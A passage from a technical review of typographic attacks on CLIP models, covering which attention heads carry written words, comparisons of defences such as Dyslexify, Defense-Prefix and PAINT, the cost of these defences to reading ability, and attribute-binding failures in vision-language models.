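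$$\hat y_\ell = w^{\top}h^{\ell}_{\text{cls}}+b$$

from the class token's state $h^{\ell}_{\text{cls}}$ at layer $\ell$. One probe had to name the object and the other the written word. High accuracy means that the class token carries the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The probes for the object improved gradually from layer to layer. The probes for the written word did poorly in the first half of the network, improved abruptly in the second half and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. This pattern shows where in the network the word reaches the class token, but the patches may represent letters in earlier layers, before any attention head passes them on.

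Within a layer, attention raised the accuracy of both probes, while the MLPs tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues counted how many principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variation in the class token. In ViT-Base, this number mostly rose after attention and fell after the MLPs, especially in layers 3 to 7, with exceptions in the last few layers. This suggests that the MLPs compress the information. The word may still survive in a form that a linear probe misses, so a lower probe score does not prove that an MLP deletes it.

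Because attention brings in the word, Hufe and colleagues searched for the heads responsible. They placed text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing, so they knew which patches showed it. Their Typographic Attention Score for head $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the weight that the class token gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$. Each fraction is the share of the head's attention to the patches that falls on text. In ViT-Base only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began to climb only after the first of them.

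The highest-scoring head, in layer 6 of 12, attended more to the patches when a picture contained text. Across ordinary ImageNet pictures, the distribution of its attention had two peaks, and the pictures in the higher one included watermarks and copyright tags. When it detected no text, the head mostly directed the class token's attention back to that token, which adds little new information.

Hufe and colleagues used this behaviour to test causation. They selected a set of heads in each model, at most 10.1% of the total. In those heads, they fixed the share of attention that the class token gives to itself and spread the rest over the patches as before. The larger they made that share, the less often the written word misled the model, so these heads do carry the word into the class token. For a picture of a firearm with the word "banana", the probability of "firearm" was 3.2% at the smallest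 share and 75.4% at the largest.

### Lexical and semantic heads

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu and colleagues object to Dyslexify's score because a head can attend to text without passing on anything about the letters. To examine each head's output instead, they train a variant of a sparse autoencoder for each layer in the last 20% of the network. Every head has its own encoder, so each feature belongs to one head, and a joint decoder predicts the output of the whole attention step. They then use two scores to separate lexical heads, which handle writing, from semantic heads, which handle objects.

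The Clarity Score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to each other. For a feature $c$ with $N$ activating pictures, whose CLIP embeddings of length 1 are $e_1,\dots,e_N$, it is the average cosine over all pairs:

$$\text{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}e_i\cdot e_j$$

A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures all show Siamese cats, while a feature for lettering scores low because its pictures may show objects as different as a product label, a book cover and an engraved plaque. Abstract features can also score low, as they can on Pach and colleagues' similarity score, so a low score alone is weak evidence of reading.

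The Text Attribution Score measures whether text patches are what activates the feature. Let $a_j$ be the head's attention weight for position $j$, and let $g_j$ measure how strongly the information from that position points in the feature's direction. The head's contribution to the feature is $b_c=\sum_j a_jg_j$. Raising the attention score $s_j$, the number from which the softmax computes $a_j$, changes this contribution at the rate

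$$\frac{\partial b_c}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(g_j-b_c)$$

The rate is positive only if the position supports the feature more than the weighted average does. The Text Attribution Score sets negative rates to zero and averages the result over a set of patches $M$. Its normalised form compares the patches with text to the remaining patches:

$$\text{TAS}(c,M)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\max\!\big(0,\,a_j(g_j-b_c)\big),\qquad \text{nTAS}(c)=\frac{\text{TAS}(c,\text{text})}{\text{TAS}(c,\text{text})+\text{TAS}(c,\text{rest})}$$

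In an invented example with one text patch and two others, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the values of $g_j$ are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1. Then $b_c$ is 1.47 and the three rates are 0.265, 0.009 and −0.274. With the negative rate counted as zero, the text patch scores 0.265 and the other two average 0.0045, so the normalised score is about 0.98. The feature depends almost entirely on the text, although the second patch also points in the feature's direction.

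A head's score is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues compare heads within each layer and call a head lexical if its Clarity Score is more than one standard deviation below the layer's mean, or if its normalised Text Attribution Score is far enough above the layer's mean. The method picks out only these extreme heads and leaves those near the average unassigned. In the late layers of all five models tested, the two scores were strongly negatively correlated. This agreement matters because one score comes from similarities between pictures and the other from the effect of text patches.

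When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the Text Attribution Score ranked the heads of ViT-Base in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.978). The score therefore detects heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it has meaning. In ViT-Base, a blank strip at the edge of the picture gave a similarly useful ranking, so some of its "lexical" heads may simply respond to borders. In the larger ViT-Huge, strips without letters were of little use for ranking heads.

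The Clarity Score has a different weakness, which is that its ranking of heads depends on the pictures used to compute it. Liu and colleagues suppressed each head alone, measured how much accuracy the model regained under attack, and compared the results with the score's ranking. For ViT-Base, the rank correlation was 0.61 when they computed the score on 2,500 ordinary pictures, but 0.17 when the pictures carried words from a set of only five. CLIP places pictures with the same word close together, which makes a feature for lettering look like a feature for one kind of object. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, a model trained without captions, avoided the problem.

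### The same search with random directions

The group's other 2026 paper, on training-free localisation, replaces the trained features with random directions in each head's output space, 16 per dimension, and computes the normalised Text Attribution Score for each direction. A head counts as lexical if its average score is more than one standard deviation above its layer's mean. The search used 1,280 images and took less than a minute per model on one graphics processor.

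Random directions can work because nearly every direction overlaps slightly with whatever the text patches have in common. Liu and colleagues split the information from a patch into a target concept and everything else:

$$v_j=\alpha_jc+\xi_j,\qquad \langle v_j,u\rangle=\alpha_j\langle c,u\rangle+\langle\xi_j,u\rangle$$

A random direction $u$ is useful when the first term outweighs the second. This happens more often within a single head, because the other heads' content does not interfere there. If a direction succeeds with probability $p$, the number of draws required for at least one success with probability $P$ is

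$$K\ge\frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

so with $p=0.01$ and $P=0.99$ it takes 459 draws.

The derivation does not quite match the procedure, which averages over all directions instead of looking for the best one. There is a simpler explanation in the attribution formula. Averaged over random directions, the unnormalised score of a patch is proportional to its attention weight times the distance between its content and the head's overall output. A head therefore scores highly when it attends to text and receives unusual content from it, even if no particular concept is found.

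The two methods performed about equally on attacked pictures. Suppressing the heads found with random directions gave an average accuracy of 71.7% on RTA-100, compared with 70.8% for the heads found with the Text Attribution Score and trained features. The later study also found that a direct gradient measure without trained features ranked the heads slightly better than its own Text Attribution Score. The trained features help mainly with the Clarity Score, which requires no added text, and with seeing what a head responds to.

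Reading is concentrated in a small number of heads. In ViT-Huge, suppressing the 15 of 512 heads selected at the default threshold raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%, and suppressing only the four that passed a stricter threshold raised it to 66.5%. These lists of heads are incomplete, because both papers by Liu and colleagues search only the last fifth of the network and so cannot select the layer-6 head that scored highest in Dyslexify. The head that reads best can also vary with the text. In one ViT-Base example, a head in the tenth layer picked out the word "cauliflower" on a neon sign but missed "pot" on a sticky note, while a head in the eleventh layer did better on the note.

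### Separate routes into a shared space

If a few attention heads carry most of the information about written words into the embedding, typographic errors are not necessarily a result of abstraction as a whole. The model could recognise a dog in both a photograph and a drawing through heads that have little to do with letters. Consistent with this, suppressing the lexical heads lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about one percentage point or less on average.

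The routes nevertheless end in the same region of the shared space, because captions use the word "pizza" both for the food and for a sign that reads "pizza", and training moves both pictures towards that region. Suppressing the lexical heads keeps the writing out of the space but does not teach the model to distinguish a thing from its name. It also removes the model's response to written words, which is one part of abstraction.

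The link between photographs and drawings seems to depend less on reading. Lin and colleagues' model trained on pictures without text reached 52.6% on ImageNet and averaged 40.4% on *DataComp*'s six related tests. It therefore kept 77% of its accuracy, the same share as OpenAI's ViT-Base model, which reads much better. Maini and colleagues' filter likewise raised the average on these tests from 23.2% to 27.5%. Most of these tests use photographs, so the averages could hide a loss on drawings. Suppressing lexical heads lowers accuracy only slightly, but this was measured on photographs of aircraft, food and everyday objects, so it doesn't show whether those heads also help the model recognise drawings or symbols.

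## Suppressing written text and what it costs

Suppressing the attention heads that carry written words into the embedding is one way to defend a contrastive model against typographic attacks. Earlier defences changed the finished embeddings, the image encoder's weights or the text of the labels.

| Defence | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned projection (2022) | both embeddings, after the encoders | training on labelled photographs with and without added words |
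| PAINT (2022) | the weights of the image encoder | fine-tuning on labelled photographs with added words |
| Defense-Prefix (2023) | the text of each label | training one vector on the same kind of photographs |
| Dyslexify (2025) | the output of some attention heads | labelled photographs to test the heads on, but no training |
| Gated suppression (2026) | the attention of some heads, for some pictures | unlabelled photographs to find and calibrate the heads, and labelled attacked ones to set a threshold |

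### Projecting the embeddings

Materzyńska and colleagues multiplied the embeddings of both images and texts by a learned matrix $W$ that reduces 512 dimensions to 256. The model then compares a picture $x$ with a label $y$ in the smaller space:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{(Wx)\cdot(Wy)}{\lVert Wx\rVert\,\lVert Wy\rVert}$$

They trained $W$ on ImageNet photographs, copies with a random string added, and pictures of the strings alone. The loss rewarded $W$ for matching a photograph with its label and with its altered copy, and penalised matches that relied on the string. Another term, $\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$, kept the rows of $W$ at right angles and close to length 1, so that $W$ discarded some directions without stretching the rest. Without that term, accuracy on clean photographs dropped to 12.9%.

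The projection raised a ViT-Base model's accuracy on photographs with added text from 33.0% to 40.6%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%, a loss almost as large as the gain.

The researchers also trained a matrix to keep the writing and discard everything else. With only 64 dimensions, it matched pictures of words with the right word 91.9% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the full embeddings. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 0.2%. Writing and objects therefore occupy partly separate directions in the embedding, but the drop in performance caused by the first matrix shows that a single linear map does not separate them cleanly.

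### Changing the weights or the labels

Ilharco and colleagues developed PAINT, which starts by fine-tuning the image encoder on photographs with misleading words. It then mixes the new weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.20 to 0.40 and $\alpha$ is 0.35, the patched model uses 0.27. A small $\alpha$ keeps the model close to the original, which limits both how much it forgets and how much it learns to ignore text.

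Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix is a single trained vector that goes in front of the object's name in the label, between "a photo of a" and "dog". The training loss has two parts:

$$L=-\log p_{\text{prefix}}(\text{object}\mid\text{attacked picture})+3\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\Vert\,p_{\text{prefix}}\big)$$

The first part of the loss falls when the model names the object despite the added word. The second part measures, on clean photographs, how far the label probabilities with the prefix, $p_{\text{prefix}}$, differ from those without it, $p$. This second part stops the prefix from changing the meaning of the labels. In Azuma and Matsui's tests, average clean accuracy on ten datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.9% when the loss included it and to 55.4% when it did not.

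The comparison of the three defences uses a ViT-Base model with 32-pixel patches. The synthetic attacks are pictures from the ten datasets with words added by computer, and the real ones are photographs, from three collections, of objects with written labels on them.

| Defence | Clean | Synthetic attacks | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
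| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The projection, trained on ImageNet, did well on real attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. The loss was larger on some other subjects, such as 18 points on car models. On synthetic attacks against the car pictures, the projection was less accurate than the undefended model.

PAINT was best on synthetic attacks and weakest on real ones. Azuma and Matsui conclude that their prefix is more robust to changes in the text's appearance. PAINT changes the whole image encoder and may have adapted to the computer fonts it was trained on, while a single vector in the label has little capacity to do so. Azuma and Matsui fine-tuned PAINT themselves and tested it at only one value of $\alpha$, so the comparison may not show PAINT's best performance.

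The prefix leaves the picture embeddings unchanged, so the owner of an archive with millions of stored embeddings can use it without processing the pictures again. It also works in RegionCLIP, an object detector built on CLIP. On a standard detection test with the correct boxes supplied, RegionCLIP's average precision fell from 65.5 to 25.0 under attack. The prefix raised it to 41.0, recovering less than half of the loss, and did not lower the clean score.

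### Switching off heads

Dyslexify ranks attention heads by how much of their attention to image patches falls on text. Hufe and colleagues then go down the ranking and select a head to switch off if switching it off raises accuracy on photographs with added words. They stop when accuracy on photographs without added words would fall by a full percentage point, or when more than ten heads in a row have not helped. The final selection contains 8 of 144 heads in ViT-Base and 29 of 288 in ViT-Large.

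The defense zeroes out these heads' contribution to the class token. This raised the accuracy of five OpenCLIP models by 12 to 17 points on Azuma and Matsui's RTA-100 photographs. The largest accuracy losses on clean images were in ViT-Large, at 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a medical model, WhyLesionCLIP, which classifies photographs of skin lesions. Added words reduced its accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%, and accuracy on images without added words rose slightly to 84.4%. On ISIC2019, a larger collection, added words lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 55.2%, and Dyslexify raised it to 70.9%.

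A gentler method changes where a head attends instead of removing its output. Hufe and colleagues used it to test causation, and Liu and colleagues use it as their defence. Let $a_0$ be the weight that the class token gives to itself and $a_1,\dots,a_L$ the weights that it gives to the patches. The new weights are

$$a'_0=\alpha,\qquad a'_i=a_i\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}a_j}\quad\text{for } i\ge 1$$

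Here $\alpha$ is a chosen share of attention, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in PAINT. In a made-up example, an attention head has three patches, and the first contains a written word.

| | Class token | Patch with the word | Second patch | Third patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $\alpha=0.6$ | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

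The patches originally share a weight of 0.90. With $\alpha=0.6$ they share 0.40, so each weight is multiplied by 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. The word still gets two thirds of the attention to patches, but the head passes on less than half as much of the word as before. With $\alpha=1$ the head passes on nothing from any patch, including those that show the object. The method is therefore safe only for heads that contribute little to recognising objects. Liu and colleagues use $\alpha=1$ because accuracy under attack kept rising up to that value and clean accuracy hardly changed.

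To check whether the choice of heads matters, they suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each of five models. Each set was the same size as the one they had selected with the Clarity Score, which measures how similar the pictures that activate a head's features are. Suppressing the random sets lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average, depending on the model. On ImageNet pictures with text added by an image editor, it changed accuracy by between −5 and +8 points on average, while suppressing the selected heads raised it by 13 to 23. But in the largest model, the best of the 20 random sets did almost as well on these pictures as the selected set.

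Joseph and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features as another defence. Liu and colleagues write that this defence performs about as well as Defense-Prefix, but they left it out of their comparison because they could not get the code.

### Suppressing heads only when they respond strongly

The simple version of the method suppresses the same heads for every picture, even when the picture contains no text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate. For picture $x$, they measure the length of the vector that head $i$ adds to the class token:

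$$\varphi_i(x)=\Big\lVert \Big(\sum_t a_t\,v_t\Big)^{\!\top} W_O\Big\rVert,\qquad \text{suppress head } i \text{ if } \frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta$$

Here $v_t$ is the information from position $t$, and $W_O$ maps the head's output into the space of the class token. The mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ come from pictures without text. If the vector a head adds has a mean length of 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and $\theta$ is 1, the gate suppresses it at a length of 5.5 but not at 4.5.

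The gate helped most in ViT-bigG, the largest of the five models. Without it, suppressing the heads selected with the Clarity Score lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points on the split used for tuning and 3.3 points on the full benchmark. With the gate, the drop was 0.4 points on both. However, the gate let through some of the misleading text, and accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 74.7% to 70.6%.

### Clean accuracy against accuracy under attack

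The next table gives Liu and colleagues' results, averaged over five OpenCLIP models from ViT-Base to ViT-bigG. Clean accuracy is measured on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The last column averages the results on RTA-100, Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, and the PAINT photographs.

| Defence | Clean | RTA-100 | Three attack sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.5% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
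| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 66.4% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| the same, with the gate | 81.2% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| heads chosen by the Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| the same, with the gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |

Choosing heads by text attribution, which measures how much the text patches drive a head's features, raised accuracy on RTA-100 by almost 16 points and lowered it on clean pictures by 0.4. The gap between this method and Dyslexify is smaller when Dyslexify can use more data. Hufe and colleagues, who used the full ImageNet-100 training set, report that Dyslexify averages 68.5% on RTA-100 and 81.0% on clean pictures.

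The differences in clean accuracy are mostly too small to rank the defences. For text attribution in ViT-Huge, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.9 to 0.0 points. The ViT-bigG loss of 3.3 points is an exception, with an interval from −4.0 to −2.6.

When two goals compete, a Pareto frontier shows which options are worth considering. An option is on the frontier if no other option is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In their training-free study, Liu and colleagues suppressed different numbers of heads in ViT-Huge. Suppressing 4 heads gave 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures and 66.5% on RTA-100, while suppressing 15 gave 83.3% and 76.3%. Both options are on the frontier because each is better than the other on one measure. Suppressing 24 heads gave 83.2% and 75.9%, which is worse on both measures than suppressing 15, so it is not on the frontier.

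For the larger comparison, Liu and colleagues plot clean accuracy against average accuracy on the three attack sets and report that seven of the eight points on the frontier are theirs. Pooling their results for single models gives the same count. Four of the eight points are versions of ViT-bigG and four are versions of ViT-Huge. The frontier runs from ViT-bigG with Defense-Prefix, which scores 85.4% on clean pictures and 62.2% under attack, to ViT-Huge with the heads chosen by the Clarity Score, which scores 83.3% and 79.3%.

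The frontier therefore shows which combinations of model and defence do best, but the best defence for a particular model may differ. On ViT-Large, Defense-Prefix averaged 70.6% across the three attack sets and the best of Liu and colleagues' four versions averaged 67.8%, at nearly the same clean accuracy. That lead came from the two smaller sets of photographs. On RTA-100, text attribution scored 67.7% and Defense-Prefix 62.9%.

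Still, the trade-off is encouraging for anyone who only needs to recognise objects, because accuracy under attack rises by 15 to 20 points while clean accuracy falls by less than one point.

### Lost reading ability

These defences suppress a model's ability to read text in images. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 does not measure this loss, because a model can name the animals and objects in ordinary photographs without reading. But it may need to read to tell a pharmacy sign from a bakery sign, recognise a logo that consists of a name, find a meme by its caption or sort scanned documents. A content filter that cannot read could miss an insult written across a harmless picture.

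Two of the groups measured this loss. Materzyńska and colleagues tested how often a picture of a word matched the right word among about 20,000. Their projection lowered this rate from 76.3% to 1.4% for real words and from 61.9% to 0.1% for nonsense strings. As they had intended, it removed almost all of the model's ability to read.

Hufe and colleagues tested the models on IIIT5K, a standard test of recognising words in pictures. Each model chose the best match for each picture from a list of candidate words.

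| Model | Short list, before | Short list, after | Longer list, before | Longer list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 55.5% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| ViT-Large | 65.8% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 15.3% |
| ViT-Huge | 63.5% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| ViT-g | 65.1% | 51.4% | 37.3% | 27.3% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 45.1% | 29.4% |

Dyslexify lowered reading accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points. ViT-Base's accuracy fell by more than half on both lists. Hufe and colleagues say the defended models are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading.

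Two models can gain similar robustness but lose different amounts of reading ability. ViT-Large and ViT-Huge gained 16.6 and 15.2 points on RTA-100, but ViT-Large lost 30 points on the short list and ViT-Huge only 12. The heads that Dyslexify selects in ViT-Huge may matter more for misreadings than for reading in general, or other heads may take over some of the reading. It might therefore be possible to choose heads that reduce misreadings with less loss of reading ability, but Hufe and colleagues optimised only for object recognition.

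Liu and colleagues did not measure reading in their contrastive models and left it to future work. Their gate is unlikely to preserve reading, because it suppresses a head when the head responds unusually strongly, and a reading head tends to do so when the picture contains text. On a street sign or a scanned page, the gate would often remove text the user needs. It lowers accuracy only slightly on ImageNet-100 because it leaves most pictures without text untouched, so that result is weak evidence of how it would affect pictures with useful text.

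Users can avoid some of the loss if they know the task in advance. The prefix and the projection leave the original embeddings available, so an application can apply either method for object recognition and skip it for searches that need reading. With PAINT or Dyslexify, the application can keep an unmodified copy of the image encoder for reading. Switching between the two versions does not help when one request needs both object recognition and reading, such as a search for a photograph of a particular shop.

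In the third sense of a trade-off, removing the failure harms an ability. Suppressing written text only slightly harms a model's ability to recognise photographed objects, but it greatly harms its ability to read, which is part of abstraction.

### Drawings and unfamiliar pictures

How much these defences harm recognition of drawings is less certain. The tests of Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify and Liu and colleagues' methods do not include ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-R or any other measure of lost robustness to distribution shift. A simple, direct test would be to run the same model on these two datasets with and without the defence. If accuracy fell more on sketches than on photographs, that would suggest that the suppressed heads also help link drawings with the things they depict.

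The closest evidence comes from other kinds of photographs, and it shows that a small average loss can include larger losses on some datasets. In Azuma and Matsui's test, the prefix lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on average over ten datasets, but accuracy on textures fell from 44.6% to 40.6%. Accuracy on satellite pictures rose from 43.0% to 43.9%. The datasets test unfamiliar subjects, though, rather than different depictions of the same object.

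ImageNet-100 is also a favourable test for some of the defences, because Azuma and Matsui trained the prefix on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, and Hufe and colleagues used such pictures to decide which heads to switch off. When Hufe and colleagues trained a prefix for ViT-Large on such pictures, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on ImageNet-100 but fell by 3.4 on aircraft. A developer who plans to use a defended model on other material should measure how the defence affects accuracy on that material.

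Lin and colleagues' results make a large drop in performance on drawings less likely, but they come from a model trained on pictures without text. Switching off heads in a model that has already been trained could have different effects.

### Accuracy still lost under attack

To measure the damage that remains after a repair, researchers have to compare the same pictures with and without the misleading word. RTA-100 has no clean copies of its pictures, so its scores cannot be subtracted from those on ImageNet-100. Hufe and colleagues made a suitable comparison possible by adding wrong category names to ImageNet-100 pictures. They also tried a defence outside the model, in which a text detector finds the writing in each picture and a program blurs it before the image encoder processes the picture.

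| Model | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, Dyslexify | Attacked, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-Large | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-Huge | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-g | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

On average, the attack lowered accuracy by 28.9 points without a defence, 8.9 with Dyslexify and 4.4 with blurring. Blurring changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points in every model. It outperformed Dyslexify in every case, although it requires no knowledge of the network. However, the detector has to process every picture, and blurring also removes useful text. Combining the two defences was generally no better than blurring alone.

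Part of the remaining 4.4 points may come from the added word and the blurred area covering part of the picture, rather than from reading. Hufe and colleagues did not test a blank patch of the same size, which would have separated this effect from text that the detector missed. The words were also in ordinary computer fonts, which are probably easier to detect than handwriting.

For photographs of real labels, the share of answers that name the written word is more informative than accuracy alone. In Liu and colleagues' training-free study, the five models named the written word in 38.0% of RTA-100 pictures before the defence was applied and in 17.4% afterwards, so the defence removed a little over half of these errors. SCAM has a clean copy of every photograph and would show the remaining loss of accuracy more directly, but neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues used it to test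 their defences.

All these figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that they could not test an adaptive attack because an attacker cannot use gradients to optimise written text. But Goh and colleagues found effective words by trying many of them, and an attacker could search for words, fonts and positions in the same way against a defended model. Liu and colleagues say that strongly warped or very faint lettering might get past their method. Accuracy could be lower than in any of the results above if the attacker knows which heads are switched off.

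## Errors from over-broad associations

Contrastive models also misclassify pictures that contain no writing. For example, a model can label a picture of snow "polar bear" because the two often appear together. Abstraction may cause some of these errors, since a model that links many forms of one concept may also link things that merely occur together. Ordinary classifiers are a useful comparison because they are much less able to link different forms of a concept. If they make the same errors after training on similar data, abstraction isn't needed to explain those errors.

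### Purple lemons

In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 pictures from 13 kinds of produce, each showing two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. CLIP had to complete a sentence about one of the two, such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is", with red, yellow, purple, green or orange. The main tests used RN50x4, the model whose neurons Goh and colleagues had studied.

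Yamada and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign one object's colour to another object in the same image, which they call concept association bias. With a single object in the image, CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time. With two objects, it chose the right colour in only 1.1% of cases, far below the 20% expected from guessing, and chose the other object's colour in 93.2% (a figure caption in the same paper gives 80%). For example, it chose "purple" as the colour of a lemon shown next to an aubergine.

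When a picture shows a lemon and an aubergine, CLIP can prefer a sentence that calls the lemon purple. One proposed explanation is that CLIP treats both the picture and the sentence as unordered bags of concepts and prefers the sentence that accounts for more of the picture. The word "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "yellow" contributes little. Adding "purple" partly accounts for the aubergine, which the sentence otherwise leaves out.

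For example, suppose that each concept has one coordinate, and that each word adds 1 to its own concept and 0.5 to the concept usually associated with it. Then "lemon" adds 1 to lemon and 0.5 to yellow, and "purple" adds 1 to purple and 0.5 to aubergine.

| | Lemon | Yellow | Aubergine | Purple | Cosine with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| "yellow lemon" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
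| "purple lemon" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |

If the words had no such partners, both phrases would have a cosine of 0.71 and the model would have to guess between the two colours. Yamada and colleagues tested this with generated pictures of produce in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. CLIP still named the colour of a single object correctly about 80% of the time. With two objects, it gave the right colour in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%. CLIP no longer strongly preferred the wrong colour, but it still couldn't tell which colour belonged to which object.

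The same bias appears in less artificial settings. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's errors on colour questions about ordinary photographs and attributed roughly half to it. For example, when asked the colour of a banana pictured with black-and-white portraits, CLIP answered "black". They also found the bias when they asked about parts, such as a person's clothes or a camera's lens, instead of colours. A larger image encoder did not reduce the bias.

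Other models made these errors less often, depending on how they compare pictures with text. BLIP and its successor BLIP-2 can score a caption in three ways: by comparing separate embeddings, by processing the picture and the text together, or by predicting the caption word by word. OFA learned only by predicting text.

| Model and method | Right colour | Other object's colour |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, separate embeddings | 1.1% | 93.2% |
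| BLIP, separate embeddings | 8.6% | 87.9% |
| BLIP, joint processing | 12.3% | 84.1% |
| BLIP, word prediction | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| BLIP-2, separate embeddings | 13.8% | 84.0% |
| BLIP-2, joint processing | 33.0% | 62.7% |
| BLIP-2, word prediction | 35.9% | 55.8% |
| OFA, word prediction | 85.5% | 7.8% |

OFA differs from CLIP in its data and design as well as its loss, so the comparisons within BLIP and BLIP-2 are more informative, and they show the same pattern. Goh and colleagues found similar multimodal features in a version of CLIP that learned to predict text, so a model can apparently have the abstraction without the contrastive loss. The colour errors, however, depend heavily on how the model compares pictures with text. An ordinary classifier can't be compared directly with these models because it can't take a question about one of two objects.

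### Why a sum of words loses the pairing

Naming the lemon's colour requires binding, which means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object. A representation that simply adds up its concepts cannot do this. Take four coordinates for red, blue, cube and sphere:

$$\text{red cube}+\text{blue sphere}=(1,0,1,0)+(0,1,0,1)=(1,1,1,1)$$
$$\text{blue cube}+\text{red sphere}=(0,1,1,0)+(1,0,0,1)=(1,1,1,1)$$

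The two captions have the same embedding, so every picture has the same cosine with both. Improving the image encoder wouldn't help.

The training loss does little to teach a model which attribute belongs to which object. A batch of random web captions will rarely contain both "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere", so identifying the concepts in an image is normally enough to find the right caption.

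*Winoground*, a 2022 test by Thrush and colleagues, removes this shortcut. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. On the strictest measure, the group score, a model must choose the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption, so both correct pairings must score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would meet this condition for one item in six, or 16.7%. A model that ignored word order entirely would score zero, because the two captions would tie for every picture.

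Yamada and colleagues report that CLIP's group score on *Winoground* is 7.2%. BLIP scores 8.0% when it compares separate embeddings and 20.6% when it processes picture and text together, and BLIP-2 scores 8.5% and 23.5% in the same two settings. Diwan and colleagues found that binding is only part of the difficulty, since *Winoground* also requires common sense and the ability to spot small objects.

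### Tests that a model can pass without looking

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test called *ARO*, for attribution, relation and order. They altered photo captions by swapping attributes, swapping the two things in a relation or shuffling the words, then tested whether a model picks the original caption for the photo. CLIP did only somewhat better than guessing on swapped attributes and relations.

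They then trained CLIP with hard negatives, wrong captions made by rearranging the right one. If $y_i^-$ is the embedding of the rearranged caption for picture $i$, the loss for choosing the caption becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{e^{x_i\cdot y_i^-/\tau}+\sum_{j}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}$$

For a bag-of-words model, the hard negative $y_i^-$ equals the right caption $y_i$, so the right caption can get a probability of at most one half, and the loss cannot fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Without the hard negative, the loss could fall almost to zero. Training with the hard negative therefore rewards sensitivity to word order, and scores on *ARO* rose considerably.

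Some of that gain may have little to do with the images. A reader can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph. In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues showed that text-only models can beat CLIP on tests of this kind, because the altered captions are often implausible or ungrammatical. A text encoder trained on such captions can lower its loss by learning to recognise odd sentences. *SugarCrepe* uses a language model to write fluent, plausible wrong captions and filters the test so that models can't identify the correct caption from the text alone. Training with hard negatives improved results much less on this test than on the older ones.

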